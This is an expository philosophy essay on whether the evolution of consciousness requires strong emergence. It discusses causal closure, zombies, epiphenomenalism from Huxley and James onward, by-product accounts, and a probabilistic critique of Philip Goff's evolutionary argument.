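# Whether the evolution of consciousness requires strong emergence

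## What do consciousness, causal closure and strong emergence mean?

The evolution of consciousness is the problem of how and why some living things came to have experiences. Biologists often explain a trait by what it does. For example, hearts move blood, and eyes let an animal steer. Experience is harder to explain this way, because it is far from obvious that a pain or a colour does anything that the nerve cells behind it would not do anyway. The American psychologist and philosopher William James argued in the nineteenth century that feelings must have effects, since selection could hardly have shaped them otherwise. The British philosopher Philip Goff went further in a 2023 *Scientific American* article, "Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry", arguing that the evolution of consciousness cannot be explained if physics settles everything a brain does. On this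 view, conscious organisms behave in ways that physics and chemistry alone would not produce.

Philosophers call a whole with such powers strongly emergent. If Goff is right, a fact about evolution is evidence that some particles in living brains move in ways that the laws of particle physics do not predict. This is a strong conclusion to draw from natural selection, and critics object to several parts of the argument. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "strong emergence" has two meanings in the literature and Goff's conclusion concerns only one of them.

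### Consciousness and causal closure

When someone picks up a pan by its hot handle, sensors in the skin fire, signals run to the spinal cord and back, muscles contract and the hand lets go. The person also feels pain. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as this pain. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Philosophers often call this "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from other senses of the word.

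The word's other senses are common enough to cause confusion. David Chalmers (2002) points out in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that people also use it for the ability to tell stimuli apart, to report information, to monitor one's own internal states or to control behaviour. Chalmers calls explaining these abilities the "easy problems". Solving them may take a century of neuroscience, but everyone knows that an answer would describe a mechanism that produces the ability. For example, a robot gripper with a temperature sensor could let go of the pan, and an engineer could explain exactly how. The hard problem is to explain why, in humans, exercising these abilities comes with an experience. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that any such question remains once the abilities have been explained. Most of the argument about evolution is among people who think it does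 remain.

The hand opened because muscle fibres changed their tension, which happened because certain nerve cells fired, which happened because charged atoms crossed their membranes, and so on back to the heat in the metal. Causal closure is the claim that this chain never leaves the physical world, and that prior physical events alone cause every physical event or fix its chances. The definition includes chances because quantum theory gives probabilities where older physics gave certainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives a rougher version, in which any physical effect at the fundamental level has a purely physical cause at that level.

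Someone who accepts causal closure can still believe that pain makes the hand let go, provided that pain is itself one of the physical events that cause the movement. They can also believe that pain is not physical, but then it has no physical effects. Closure is not a truth of logic, but according to David Yates (2013), in *Emergence* in the Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind, many philosophers think that science has progressed far enough to establish it. Chalmers is more guarded. He finds closure attractive and the direct evidence against it slight, but denies that current physics rules out a role for the mind.

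### Zombies

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imagined molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. Because it is physically identical to the person, it behaves in the same way. If it picks up a hot pan, it drops the pan, swears and runs its hand under the tap, but it feels no pain.

Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, and Chalmers, who did most to make them famous, sees little reason to. They matter because of an argument:

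1. Zombies are conceivable. Nobody who thinks the idea through finds a contradiction in it.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible in the widest sense, so that a universe with different laws could have contained them.
3. If they are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, because in a zombie universe all the physical facts are in place and consciousness is missing.

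Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or nothing over and above the physical, reject either step 1 or step 2. Dennett's side rejects step 1 because they think that, on reflection, anything that does everything a conscious person does is conscious. A larger group accepts step 1 but rejects step 2. Yates compares the mistake to Lois Lane's when she thinks that Clark Kent could not be Superman. She can imagine them in different rooms, but they are the same man, and what she imagines reflects how she thinks of him. In the same way, the concept of pain may be so unlike the concept of a firing neuron that people can always imagine one without the other, even if the two are a single thing.

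The zombie thought experiment also depends on an unstated assumption about causes. A zombie behaves like its human twin because its particles move in the same way. If the human's pain moves particles, then something else must move them in the zombie, or they must move that way for no reason. So if pain does move particles, a person whose pain was removed, leaving only the laws of particles to govern the body, would soon begin to act differently.

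### Emergence, weak and strong

Scientists use "emergence" very broadly. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, though its individual atoms are not. This broad use is harmless, but it applies to almost everything. Chalmers once remarked that by such a standard, file cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties.

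The evolutionary argument depends on whether the properties of a whole could, in principle, be worked out from its parts. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers 2002), a workshop paper that formed the basis of *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), uses this test to classify cases of emergence. A phenomenon is weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A small cluster of cells, known as a glider, moves diagonally across the grid until something gets in its way. This movement is unexpected given the rule, but anyone can work it out by applying the rule step by step to the starting pattern.

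Temperature works in the same way, and *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) uses it as a model case. A single gas particle has no temperature. A gas of N particles, each of mass m, has the temperature m⟨v²⟩/3, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds and the units set Boltzmann's constant to one. This holds up to a fluctuation that shrinks as 1/√N, which is negligible for the enormous N of an ordinary gas. Temperature is new at the level of the gas, but it can be calculated from the particles' mass and speeds.

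For Chalmers, strong emergence occurs when truths about a whole are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about its parts. He thinks there is "exactly one clear case" of it, consciousness. One of his reasons is that a zombie world is conceivable. The other is a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson made famous. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, and it seems that she could not have deduced this inside the room.

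Chemistry is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. Chemists may be unable to derive their laws from those of physics, but Chalmers argues that a being who knew where every atom was, throughout space and time, could work out where the molecules were, and then the facts of biology and even economics. The being could not work out the facts about experience. Chalmers still thinks that, in the actual world, an exact copy of a brain would have the same experiences. He thinks a basic law of nature guarantees this, and that physicists could not derive it from the laws they already have. He calls such laws psychophysical.

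A property could be impossible to deduce, and so meet this definition, without having any effect on matter. Chalmers separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and he allows either without the other. He considers consciousness an emergent quality. His test for emergent behaviour is stricter. The imagined calculator gets only the laws of particles and the state of the world at the start, because all the facts about particles at all times would already include their movements. It must work those movements out. If wholes such as brains have causal principles of their own, it will fail, even for the particles. Philosophers call this influence of a whole on its parts downward causation. Chalmers finds the idea coherent but knows of no compelling example. He thinks quantum measurement is the likeliest place to find one, and he describes the question as "wide open".

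Other philosophers include the causal claim in the definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* compares Chalmers with Timothy O'Connor, whose 1994 definition requires that a strongly emergent property have a downward influence on the behaviour of the parts. Two people can therefore agree that consciousness is strongly emergent but disagree about whether it affects any particle. Goff needs O'Connor's sense, because natural selection cannot act on a quality that has no physical effects. This report uses "strong emergence" to mean that a whole has new causal powers, so that its parts move in ways that their own laws do not predict even in principle. It uses "non-deducibility" for the weaker claim that nobody can derive the facts about experience from the physical facts.

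### Two reasons a deduction can fail

Yates gives the clearest account of why one of the two claims could be true without the other, starting with a deduction that succeeds. Water boils at 100°C and hydrogen sulphide, a chemically similar compound, at about −60°C, because water is far more cohesive. To deduce this difference from physics, one first defines cohesiveness by its causal role, so that a cohesive thing is one whose parts attract each other, and then looks for something physical that fills the role. Because of their shape, water molecules carry a positive charge on one side and a negative charge on the other, so they attract each other and form bonds that hydrogen sulphide molecules do not. This completes the deduction, because there is nothing more to being cohesive than having parts that attract each other.

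A deduction of this sort can fail at the first stage, when there is more to a property than its causal role. For example, one can describe pain as the state that tissue damage causes and that makes people say "ouch". Many philosophers think this description leaves out the painfulness, which is what they wanted to explain. Yates calls this missing part a qualitative nature.

It can also fail at the second stage. Suppose water molecules had no charged sides but water was still a liquid at room temperature. Physicists who understood hydrogen and oxygen perfectly would wrongly predict a gas. The role of cohesiveness would be clear, but nothing in the molecules would fill it, so the cohesion would be a new causal power of the water as a whole.

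Each failure can happen without the other. The imaginary water has a new power but no inner feel. Pain might have the feel with or without a new power. So even if the argument from Mary's surprise at seeing red succeeds, it is no evidence that seeing red has any effects. Conversely, if someone found particles in a brain that didn't follow the usual laws, it would take a further argument to show that consciousness was responsible.

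Yates and Chalmers use different labels. Yates applies "weak ontological emergence" to a property with a qualitative nature and no new powers, which Chalmers calls strong emergence. Yates also allows that a deduction may fail only because of human limits. A tornado is nothing over and above moving air, but no forecaster can say exactly when and where one will form. Similarly, physicalists of the Lois Lane sort accept that pain cannot be deduced from physical facts, but attribute this to the way people think.

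### The perfect predictor

In *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to critics, Goff describes a superintelligence like the one imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It knows everything about the particles and fields in a brain at one moment. It also knows the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with gravity in its weak-field form and covers all everyday matter. Its task is to work out the state of the brain a moment later. Goff uses the example only to explain strong emergence, but we can use it to distinguish the other cases just as well. Suppose the brain belongs to the person with the pan.

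If pain is weakly emergent, the predictor can work out everything else once it has every particle right. It can tell that the hand will open, that the person will swear and that the burn hurts. The pain, like the glider, may still have been hard to foresee.

Under non-deducibility alone, it predicts the movements just as well. It knows which muscles will contract and exactly what sounds the person will make, but it cannot derive that any of this hurts, or what the pain feels like. An observer who checked its predictions against the brain, particle by particle, would never find a mistake. Yates therefore doubts that scientific progress could ever settle whether consciousness is a further property or a physical one under an unfamiliar description, since the laws of physics are the same either way.

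Under strong emergence, the predictor gets some of the movements wrong. A few particles in the brain end up in different places than the Core Theory predicts, because the brain as a whole has causal powers that the predictor didn't know about. Since quantum theory gives probabilities, the error could also be statistical. For example, an event that the predictor expected half the time might happen more often. Either way, the error is about particles, and someone could in principle detect it. Goff denies that this would make the Core Theory false, but the physicist Sean Carroll disagrees.

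Modern discussion of these ideas goes back to C. D. Broad's *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), which imagines a predictor called a "mathematical archangel" that can see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemical compounds were emergent, as Broad thought they might well be, the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. Even if they were not, it could work out the structure of ammonia and its effects on the nerves of the nose and still not know what ammonia smells like. Physicists soon explained chemical bonding with quantum mechanics, so silver chloride no longer works as an example, but the smell of ammonia still does.

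### Where the main positions stand

Two questions are enough to tell the main views of consciousness apart.

| Position | Is consciousness physical? | Does it change what particles do? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Yes | Only as a physical process, which the laws of particles already cover |
| Epiphenomenalism | No; the brain produces it | No |
| Interactionism | No; mind and body are distinct | Yes, and the body affects the mind in turn |
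| Russellian panpsychism | It is the inner nature of physical things | It is behind everything they do, with no departure from the laws of particles |
| Strong emergentism | No, though the brain that has it consists of nothing but physical parts | Yes; the whole has powers that its particles lack |

Of the five views in the table, interactionists and strong emergentists have to give up causal closure, while holders of the other three can keep it. Interactionism and strong emergentism differ only slightly. René Descartes, the most famous interactionist, thought the mind was a separate substance, while strong emergentists add only new properties with new effects. Chalmers accordingly classifies this kind of emergentism as a form of interactionism.

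Russellian panpsychism is the hardest of the five to place, and it matters here because Goff defends a version of it. It starts from Bertrand Russell's observation that physicists describe things by their relations and behaviour. They define mass, for instance, by resistance to acceleration, and don't describe what the thing with the mass is like in itself. Panpsychists propose that this inner nature is a very simple form of consciousness. Goff compares physics to a game of chess between players who do not know what the pieces are made of. On this view, consciousness can act without a gap in the laws of physics because the particles that obey those laws are already conscious, so the perfect predictor would still get every movement right.

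Panpsychists have no agreed solution to the combination problem, which is how a vast number of tiny experiences could add up to the single, organised experience of a person holding a pan. Goff distinguishes two forms of panpsychism, one in which human consciousness is only weakly emergent from the simple kind and one in which whole brains have causal powers of their own. He once defended the weak form, arguing that science would probably have found strong emergence in the brain by now if it existed. Conversations with neuroscientists have since led him to doubt that argument, and he regards the matter as open.

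Epiphenomenalists accept the strangest consequence in the table, that the pain plays no part in making the hand let go or in making its owner say "that hurt". Chalmers, who thinks the view coherent but inelegant, replies on their behalf that no observation contradicts it. People repeatedly notice that sudden movements follow pains and conclude that the pain caused the movement. They would notice the same sequence and draw the same conclusion if nerve cells caused both.

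## Why does the evolution of consciousness need explaining, if useless traits also evolve?

The best-known statement of epiphenomenalism is a lecture by the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Huxley agreed with Descartes that animals are machines, but rejected his claim that they feel nothing. He reasoned that animals have a less developed form of the part of the brain that seems to produce consciousness in people, and that complex things in nature seldom appear without simpler forerunners. But he thought that animals' feelings have no effect on their behavior.

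Some of Huxley's evidence came from damaged brains. A frog could still walk, hop and swim after a physiologist had removed the front of its brain, and Huxley assumed that such a frog was no longer conscious. He also described a French soldier with a head wound, whom he called F., who occasionally fell into an abnormal state in which he seemed to miss most of what went on around him. During one of these spells, F. was writing a letter on a pile of paper when the experimenters pulled away the top sheet. He looked slightly surprised and carried on writing on the next one. They kept doing this until the fifth sheet held only his signature. F. then went back to the top of the almost blank page, moved his lips as if reading the letter, and made corrections where the faulty words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious during these spells, but he thought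 the frog gave good reason to assume he wasn't.

Cases like these show at most that complicated behaviour can occur without consciousness, not that consciousness never affects behaviour. Huxley also argued that pricking a finger with a pin is enough to confirm that changes in the nerves cause feelings, but he knew of no comparable evidence that feelings cause changes in the nerves. So he compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it, and he thought the comparison held for people too. In his view, when someone decides to stand up, the feeling of deciding is a sign that the brain has begun the movement and plays no part in beginning it.

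### Two questions about evolution

Huxley's view is in tension with Darwin's. If feelings make no difference to what an animal does, natural selection cannot favor them. William James made this point five years later in *Are We Automata?* (1879), much of which he reused in a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He observed that consciousness has evolved slowly through the animal kingdom, as useful organs do. Finding a use for it would refute Huxley's theory.

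James proposed that consciousness steers brains that have grown too complicated to steer themselves. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres responds predictably to each prod, but it has few responses. A large brain can respond to almost anything, but this flexibility makes it unstable, so a tiny influence may change what it does. James compared its behaviour to throws of dice, and suggested that consciousness loads the dice in favour of whatever the animal wants. His proposal fits the fact that people are intensely conscious when they hesitate, for instance before a dangerous leap, and barely conscious of what they do by habit.

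This proposal looks weaker now than when it was made. A circuit that strengthens whichever option has worked before will bias choices toward that option, whether or not anything feels good. The brain is also busiest when we hesitate, so an epiphenomenalist would expect more consciousness then too.

James had another argument, about which feelings go with which events, that is much harder to answer. The existence question is why any consciousness evolved at all, and the match question is why feelings fit behaviour, so that harmful things hurt and useful things please. Philosophers now call this fit psychophysical harmony. Someone could answer the first question without answering the second. Suppose some people felt bliss when they touched a hot pan and agony when they ate, but still dropped the pan and finished their dinner as everyone else does. An explanation of why brains produce some feeling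 or other would apply to them as well as it applies to us.

### Useless traits evolve all the time

The philosopher Karl Popper put the argument about existence in its simplest form. If Huxley had been right, he wrote in 1978, mind would be useless, and in that case it could not have evolved by natural selection. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, reconstructs this as a deduction:

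1. Consciousness evolved.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, consciousness is useless.
3. Useless features do not evolve.
4. Therefore epiphenomenalism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise fails. Panpsychists may also reject the first, since they think that simple consciousness was there all along. C. D. Broad anticipated the objection to the third in 1925, and Frank Jackson made it famous in 1982 with the example of the polar bear. Polar bears have thick, warm coats, which help them survive in the Arctic. These coats are also heavy, which slows the bears down. The weight itself never helped them, but heavy coats evolved because warm coats are heavy and the warmth helped more than the weight hurt. Jackson thought that experience could accompany useful brain processes in the same way.

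Some useless traits are by-products of other traits. The human eye has a blind spot because the nerve fibres leave through a hole in the retina, and nobody thinks the blind spot is useful. The navel is a scar left by the umbilical cord. Traits that are not by-products can also spread by chance, especially in small populations.

Limiting Popper's premise to complicated traits might repair it, since an eye or a wing is most unlikely to have come about by accident. Nichols and Grantham take this approach in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*. Biologists often infer from an organ's complexity that it is an adaptation, before they know what it does. Consciousness looks complex too, because it combines sight, sound and touch in a single experience, which requires several brain systems to cooperate. But these systems may do all of this unconsciously, with the unified experience as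 a by-product. In that case, complexity shows only that the systems are adaptations, which nobody disputes.

Popper's deduction therefore fails as a proof. In *Consciousness and biological evolution*, Lindahl (1997) examined the argument in James, Popper and Broad and reached the same conclusion. Natural selection could have produced a consciousness that is caused by the nervous system but has no effects itself, or one that is identical with certain neural processes. Lindahl still preferred interactionism, but for other reasons.

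The polar bear is a poor model for Huxley's view in one respect, though, because the weight of its coat is useless but still has physical effects. It tires the bear and presses its feet into the snow. Even a locomotive's whistle uses up steam. An epiphenomenon, by definition, has no physical effects, and biologists know of no other by-product like that. In *Epiphenomenalism*, a chapter of a book he wrote with the neuroscientist John Eccles, Popper remarks that if a body acts on a mind and the mind doesn't act back, this is liable to conflict with Newton's law that action and reaction are equal. That law is about forces between bodies, so it may not apply here. But epiphenomenalists still have to accept a kind of effect found nowhere else in nature. This is a fair reason to dislike their view, but it has nothing to do with evolution. The lack of effects even makes the evolution of consciousness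 easier for them to explain, because selection can neither remove nor promote such a feature.

The mistake in Popper's third premise is still common. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup relies on it in *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas. He argues that materialists describe everything by quantities such as mass, charge and spin, and believe that only these quantities cause anything. What red looks like is not a quantity, so on the materialists' own view experience can have no function. An animal would be just as likely to survive without it, he says, so natural selection cannot have produced it. Kastrup concludes that consciousness did not evolve and must have been a basic fact of nature from the beginning.

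The American evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied harshly to Kastrup in *Muddled philosopher* (2020), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He objects that Kastrup confuses evolution with natural selection. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and the colour doesn't need to have a use. Much of the evolution of DNA is random drift. Coyne adds that scientists can alter or remove consciousness by interfering with the brain, which suggests that it is a property of brains, and brains certainly evolved.

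This is enough to answer the claim that consciousness *cannot* have evolved. Coyne is less convincing when he suggests that consciousness may be useful after all. He says that the pleasure of orgasm drives people to copulate and the painfulness of pain leads them to avoid injury. Everyone agrees that something in the brain produces this behavior, but Kastrup asked whether the felt quality contributes anything beyond what the nerve cells do, and Coyne assumes that it does. A materialist could give a better reply, that the felt quality is itself a physical process and so has that process's effects.

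### Why burning hurts

James's stronger argument starts from the fact that starvation, suffocation, burns, wounds and poison feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained this by natural selection, arguing that any breed of animal that enjoyed harmful things would soon die out. James agreed, but pointed out that the explanation works only if feelings affect what animals do. Enjoying suffocation would kill an animal only if the pleasure could make it put its head under water. If feelings have no effects, he could see no reason why burning should not give "thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony.

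Suppose two people pick up the same hot pan. Their nerve signals are the same and they let go at the same moment, but one feels pain and the other feels bliss. If feelings have no effects, both people cool the burn, are more careful next time, and on average have the same number of children. Natural selection would therefore not make people who feel bliss any rarer.

Mørch reads this as an inference to the best explanation, which is a weaker and more defensible kind of argument than Popper's. Let F be the fact that harmful things mostly hurt and useful things mostly please. James's claim is then that

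P(F | feelings affect behaviour) > P(F | feelings are inert),

where both probabilities take natural selection for granted. Epiphenomenalism remains possible. It just gives less reason to expect what we find, and so F counts against it.

The left-hand side is high only if feelings have the right effects. If pain made animals approach things, selection would have favored animals that found food painful. Critics such as William Robinson and Joseph Corabi have pointed to this gap, and Mørch uses it to argue for a special view of what feelings are. But the gap does not help the epiphenomenalist with the right-hand side.

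James conceded that there are exceptions, such as drunkenness, but thought they concerned things that are neither vital nor universal. He cited the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it without harm. A modern example is carbon monoxide, which kills people without making them feel short of breath. The urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide, and our ancestors rarely met carbon monoxide in dangerous amounts. The exceptions seem to fall where selection had little to work on, which is good evidence that selection shaped the pattern, but not that feelings do anything. An epiphenomenalist also believes that selection determined which events set off the brain's alarm circuits, but this doesn't answer James's question of why the alarm feels bad.

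In the standard cases of by-products, a physicist or an architect could explain why the useful trait brings the useless one along. A polar bear's warm coat has to weigh something because fur does, and anyone who knows the density of fur can work out how much. Blood has to be red because of what haemoglobin is. But nobody can explain in this way why a circuit that pulls a hand back from a hot pan should bring along pain, when bliss or nothing at all seems just as conceivable. If we call pain a by-product of the circuit, we are saying that the two go together, but James wanted to know why they do.

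### What a by-product account has to add

The philosophers Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) make the fullest case that consciousness is a by-product in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, a title borrowed from a paper by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the curved surfaces left over between the arches that hold up a dome. Some are so splendidly painted that a visitor could think the architect put them there for the paintings, but arches under a dome leave these gaps whether anyone wants them or not. On this account, consciousness doesn't need a function. It may be a by-product of complex brains, or it may be an accident that isn't connected to any useful trait.

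Robinson, Maley and Piccinini's main argument concerns what selection can act on. If two animals forage in exactly the same way but compute the strategy by different neural algorithms, selection will not favor either unless one algorithm uses more energy or differs in some other way that matters. The same is true if one animal is conscious and the other is not. So anyone who thinks that consciousness evolved for some function must show that nothing unconscious could perform it, which is difficult because people do so much unconsciously and machines do more and more. A weaker claim is that consciousness is dispensable in principle, but the animals that evolved on Earth happen to depend on it for certain tasks, much as they depend on DNA for heredity although some other molecule might have served. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini allow that consciousness would then have a function, but they think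 this claim is close to supposing that consciousness adds nothing.

The by-product explanation is a reasonable answer to the question of why consciousness exists. It needs only some general link between brains and experience, such as a law that any brain organised in a certain way is conscious. Selection would then have favoured that organisation for reasons unrelated to consciousness, and consciousness would have come with it.

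Explaining why feelings match behaviour requires a much more specific link between brain states and feelings. States that make an animal withdraw must feel bad, states that make it approach must feel good, and worse injuries must generally feel worse. The argument about foraging makes this link harder to establish. If many different circuits could make an animal withdraw from heat, and the feeling depends on the details of the circuit, then some of these circuits might produce pain, others pleasure and others nothing. Selection would not favour any of them over the others, so feelings should vary between animals and change over time within a lineage. For feelings to keep matching behaviour, they would have to depend on what the circuit does, regardless of how it does it. But then anything that did the same job would have the same feeling, and the unconscious counterpart in the original argument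 could not exist.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini's best reply is probably common descent. Vertebrates inherited many of their pain mechanisms from shared ancestors, and later aversions, such as the misery of being left out of a group, may have evolved from the older ones. If so, a few fortunate pairings of feeling and circuit long ago would account for many of today's matches. This makes the coincidence smaller but doesn't remove it, because the original pain circuit could have felt like anything or nothing without affecting how well the animals fared. The version in which consciousness evolved by accident has no obvious better reply, since random drift can spread a trait through a population but has no tendency to make it fit.

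If the feeling of pain were the activity of the circuit, as lightning is an electrical discharge, there would be no separate link between them to explain. But pain would then have the effects that the circuit's activity has, so it would not be inert.

### Talking about feelings that do nothing

Epiphenomenalists also have a problem that does not depend on evolution. People say that a burn hurts, compare headaches, and write books about consciousness. If feelings have no physical effects, no feeling has ever helped cause anyone to say or write these things.

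James argued that if Huxley was right, someone who knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings thoroughly could explain every mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without acknowledging that Shakespeare had a single thought. Feelings could not cause one another either. Good news would not make anyone happy, because the brain event that goes with hearing the news would cause the brain event that goes with joy, and the first experience would not cause the second. A person with a burned hand would say "that hurts" for the same reasons as a zombie, even though the person also feels pain.

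One can turn this into an argument:

1. People know about their own experiences and can talk about them.
2. Nobody can know or talk about a thing that makes no difference to them.
3. If epiphenomenalism is true, experiences make no difference to what goes on in anyone's brain.
4. Therefore epiphenomenalism is false.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, and the third is close to true by definition if knowing and talking are things that brains do. Epiphenomenalists have to reject the second, and Jackson showed how they could. Someone who reads in one newspaper that a football team won has excellent evidence that a rival newspaper also reported the win, because both sent reporters to the match, even though neither copied the other. Likewise, a single brain state could cause both the pain and the words "that hurts", and the words would then be a reliable sign of the pain.

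This explains how the words could be true, but not how anybody could know that they are. Readers trust the inference about newspapers because they have seen both papers on other days. A brain that feelings have never affected has had no such chance to compare the two. It is also hard to see how the word "pain" came to mean the feeling if the feeling played no part in teaching anyone the word. Chalmers has replied on the epiphenomenalists' behalf that people know their experiences by having them, which is a more direct kind of contact than any causal chain could provide. That may be right, but it leaves a person's knowledge of the pain unconnected to their saying "that hurts", which is a serious drawback. Jackson eventually gave up epiphenomenalism, partly because he could not reconcile it with the idea that we know about our experiences through their effects on us.

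The argument from reports is better than Popper's, and arguably better than James's, because it doesn't rest on any estimate of how likely our particular feelings were. But it shows only that experiences probably have effects, not whether those effects go beyond ordinary physics. If pain is a brain process, it causes the words we use to report it just as other brain processes cause their effects. The reports could also support the opposite conclusion. If nerve cells fully explain why people insist that they have indescribable inner feelings, philosophers on Dennett's side will say that there are no such feelings for people to report.

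### What biologists assume when they look for a function

Most biologists who study the evolution of consciousness start by assuming that it does something. In *How to Live in the Moment*, de Weerd and Dung (2025) assume for the sake of argument that natural selection favoured consciousness for its effects on fitness, and they point out that this entails that consciousness has effects. Lacalli (2026), in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, goes further and holds that consciousness cannot be epiphenomenal if evolution is to explain it. This is Popper's third premise again, and the by-product reply applies to it equally well. Assuming that consciousness has effects is a sensible way to begin a research programme, but researchers who start from that assumption can't also present it as a finding.

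The proposals address real problems that animals face. *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, by Fitch, Allen and Roskies, introduces a collection of them. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg connect consciousness with an open-ended form of learning, in which animals can link combinations of sights, sounds and actions to what follows. Others think that it helps an animal choose between competing needs, as when it is hungry, thirsty and in sight of a predator all at once. De Weerd and Dung describe in detail a version of this idea by the philosopher Walter Veit. Animal bodies and behaviour became far more varied in the Cambrian period, about 540 to 520 million years ago, and this made the trade-offs harder. Veit suggests that feeling good or bad evolved as a common scale on which the animal could compare quite different options and take the one that felt best.

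An animal in this position needs some such scale, but the proposal leaves open why the scale has to feel like anything. A brain could represent the value of each option by how fast certain cells fire, and compare the rates. If the feeling is the firing, then the feeling is what lets the brain compare the options. If the feeling is something further, the firing seems to be enough for the comparison without it.

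Lacalli writes that no amount of knowledge about what a signal in the brain does can show whether our awareness of the signal does anything. For simple sensations, he sees no way to rule out an unconscious mechanism that would produce the same behaviour for the same energy. He suggests that vision may be an exception. He hypothesises that small groups of neurons each produce one point of the visual scene, and that a group's position in the brain affects what the animal sees. Conscious control of the gaze could then pick out important features in a way that no reflex could. But this depends on experience having properties that an unconscious mechanism could not copy, and other cells could seemingly use a group's position without any experience.

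Experiments face the same problem. Fitch and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained monkeys to hold down a button whenever they saw a face, then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People who look at such a display report that the face and the house alternate, and the monkeys pressed and released the button as if they saw the same alternation. Recordings from the monkeys' neurons and scans of human brains showed similar activity underlying the switching. But brain activity changed whenever the experience did, so the experiment could not show which of the two caused the monkeys to press or release the button. Any comparison between conscious and unconscious perception has this problem, because the brain's state always differs between the two.

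De Weerd and Dung say that this kind of research can go ahead whether dualism or physicalism is true. They are right, and for the same reason its results will not show which is true.

Fitch and colleagues argue that if an animal must feel pain to learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, then a zombie, which feels nothing, would not learn and so would not be a perfect behavioural copy. But a zombie would fail to learn only if the feeling itself moved nerve cells in ways that the laws of particles leave out, as Goff argues. Physicalists would say instead that nothing could have the same nerve-cell activity without the feeling. Evidence about learning is consistent with both views.

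Fitch and colleagues admit that a defender of zombies could accuse them of begging the question, and they are willing to bet that science will dissolve the mystery, as it did with life. They may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair. People who thought that living things needed a vital spark doubted that chemistry could make a body grow, heal and reproduce, and chemists and biologists showed how it does. In the dispute over consciousness, everyone accepts that nerve cells can produce behavior, such as letting go of a hot pan, and the disagreement is about whether this also explains experience.

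## How does the argument get from evolution to new causal powers?

Like Huxley, Goff starts by noting that nerve cells seem able to open a burned hand whether or not the person feels pain. Whereas Huxley took this to show that pain has no effects, Goff concludes that the laws of physics do not determine everything a brain does.

The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of his Scientific American article. With the steps separated, it goes like this:

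1. Natural selection acts only on behaviour, since only behaviour matters for survival.
2. For any adaptive behaviour that goes with consciousness, an unconscious mechanism could produce the same behaviour.
3. If reductionism is true, an animal's particles and the laws of physics fix its behaviour, so it makes no difference whether the animal is conscious.
4. Therefore, if reductionism is true, natural selection could not favour conscious animals, and it is a mystery why consciousness evolved.
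5. If consciousness brings new behaviour that physics alone could not produce, and this behaviour helps animals survive, natural selection could favour conscious animals.
6. Therefore we should reject reductionism and accept that consciousness brings new behaviour.

By reductionism Goff means causal closure at the level of particles, so that only quantum chance settles whatever the particles leave open.

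Taken literally, premise 1 is false, because thick fur and a strong immune system help an animal survive and neither is behaviour. But Goff can replace "behaviour" with "physical effects" without weakening the argument, because reductionists think that the particles determine those too. With this repair, part of step 4 follows directly from premises 1 and 3. If consciousness makes no physical difference, and selection acts only on physical differences, then selection cannot favour consciousness. Step 5 is also safe, since it amounts to little more than the claim that selection can favour useful things.

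The deduction does not support the word "mystery" in step 4. Selection never favoured the weight of a polar bear's coat, but nobody finds that weight mysterious. To get from "selection did not favour it" to "nobody can explain it", Goff has to rule out by-products and every other explanation open to a reductionist. He claims that we can account for the evolution of consciousness "only if" we reject reductionism, but his article does not rule out these alternatives. A fairer reading of step 6 is that new causal powers make the evolution of consciousness less surprising than reductionism does.

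Let E be the fact that conscious animals evolved, R reductionism, and S the hypothesis that consciousness has new causal powers. Then

P(S | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | R)] × [P(S) / P(R)].

The first factor on the right is the support that evolution gives to new powers. The second is how plausible they were to begin with, which depends on the past success of physics. Suppose someone starts out thinking reductionism is a hundred times likelier than new powers. They also think conscious animals had a one in ten chance of evolving as a by-product under reductionism, but were certain to evolve with new powers. The evidence then favours new powers by a factor of ten, but reductionism is still ten times likelier.

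Even that is generous to Goff, because it assumes that the new powers were useful. A power to push particles off their usual paths could just as well give an animal seizures. If only one in five such powers would help, and consciousness spreads only when it helps, then P(E | S) is 0.2 and the factor of ten shrinks to two. These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts step 6 has to supply their own. Goff assumes that the new behaviour is useful, so he can't also count its usefulness as something his theory explains.

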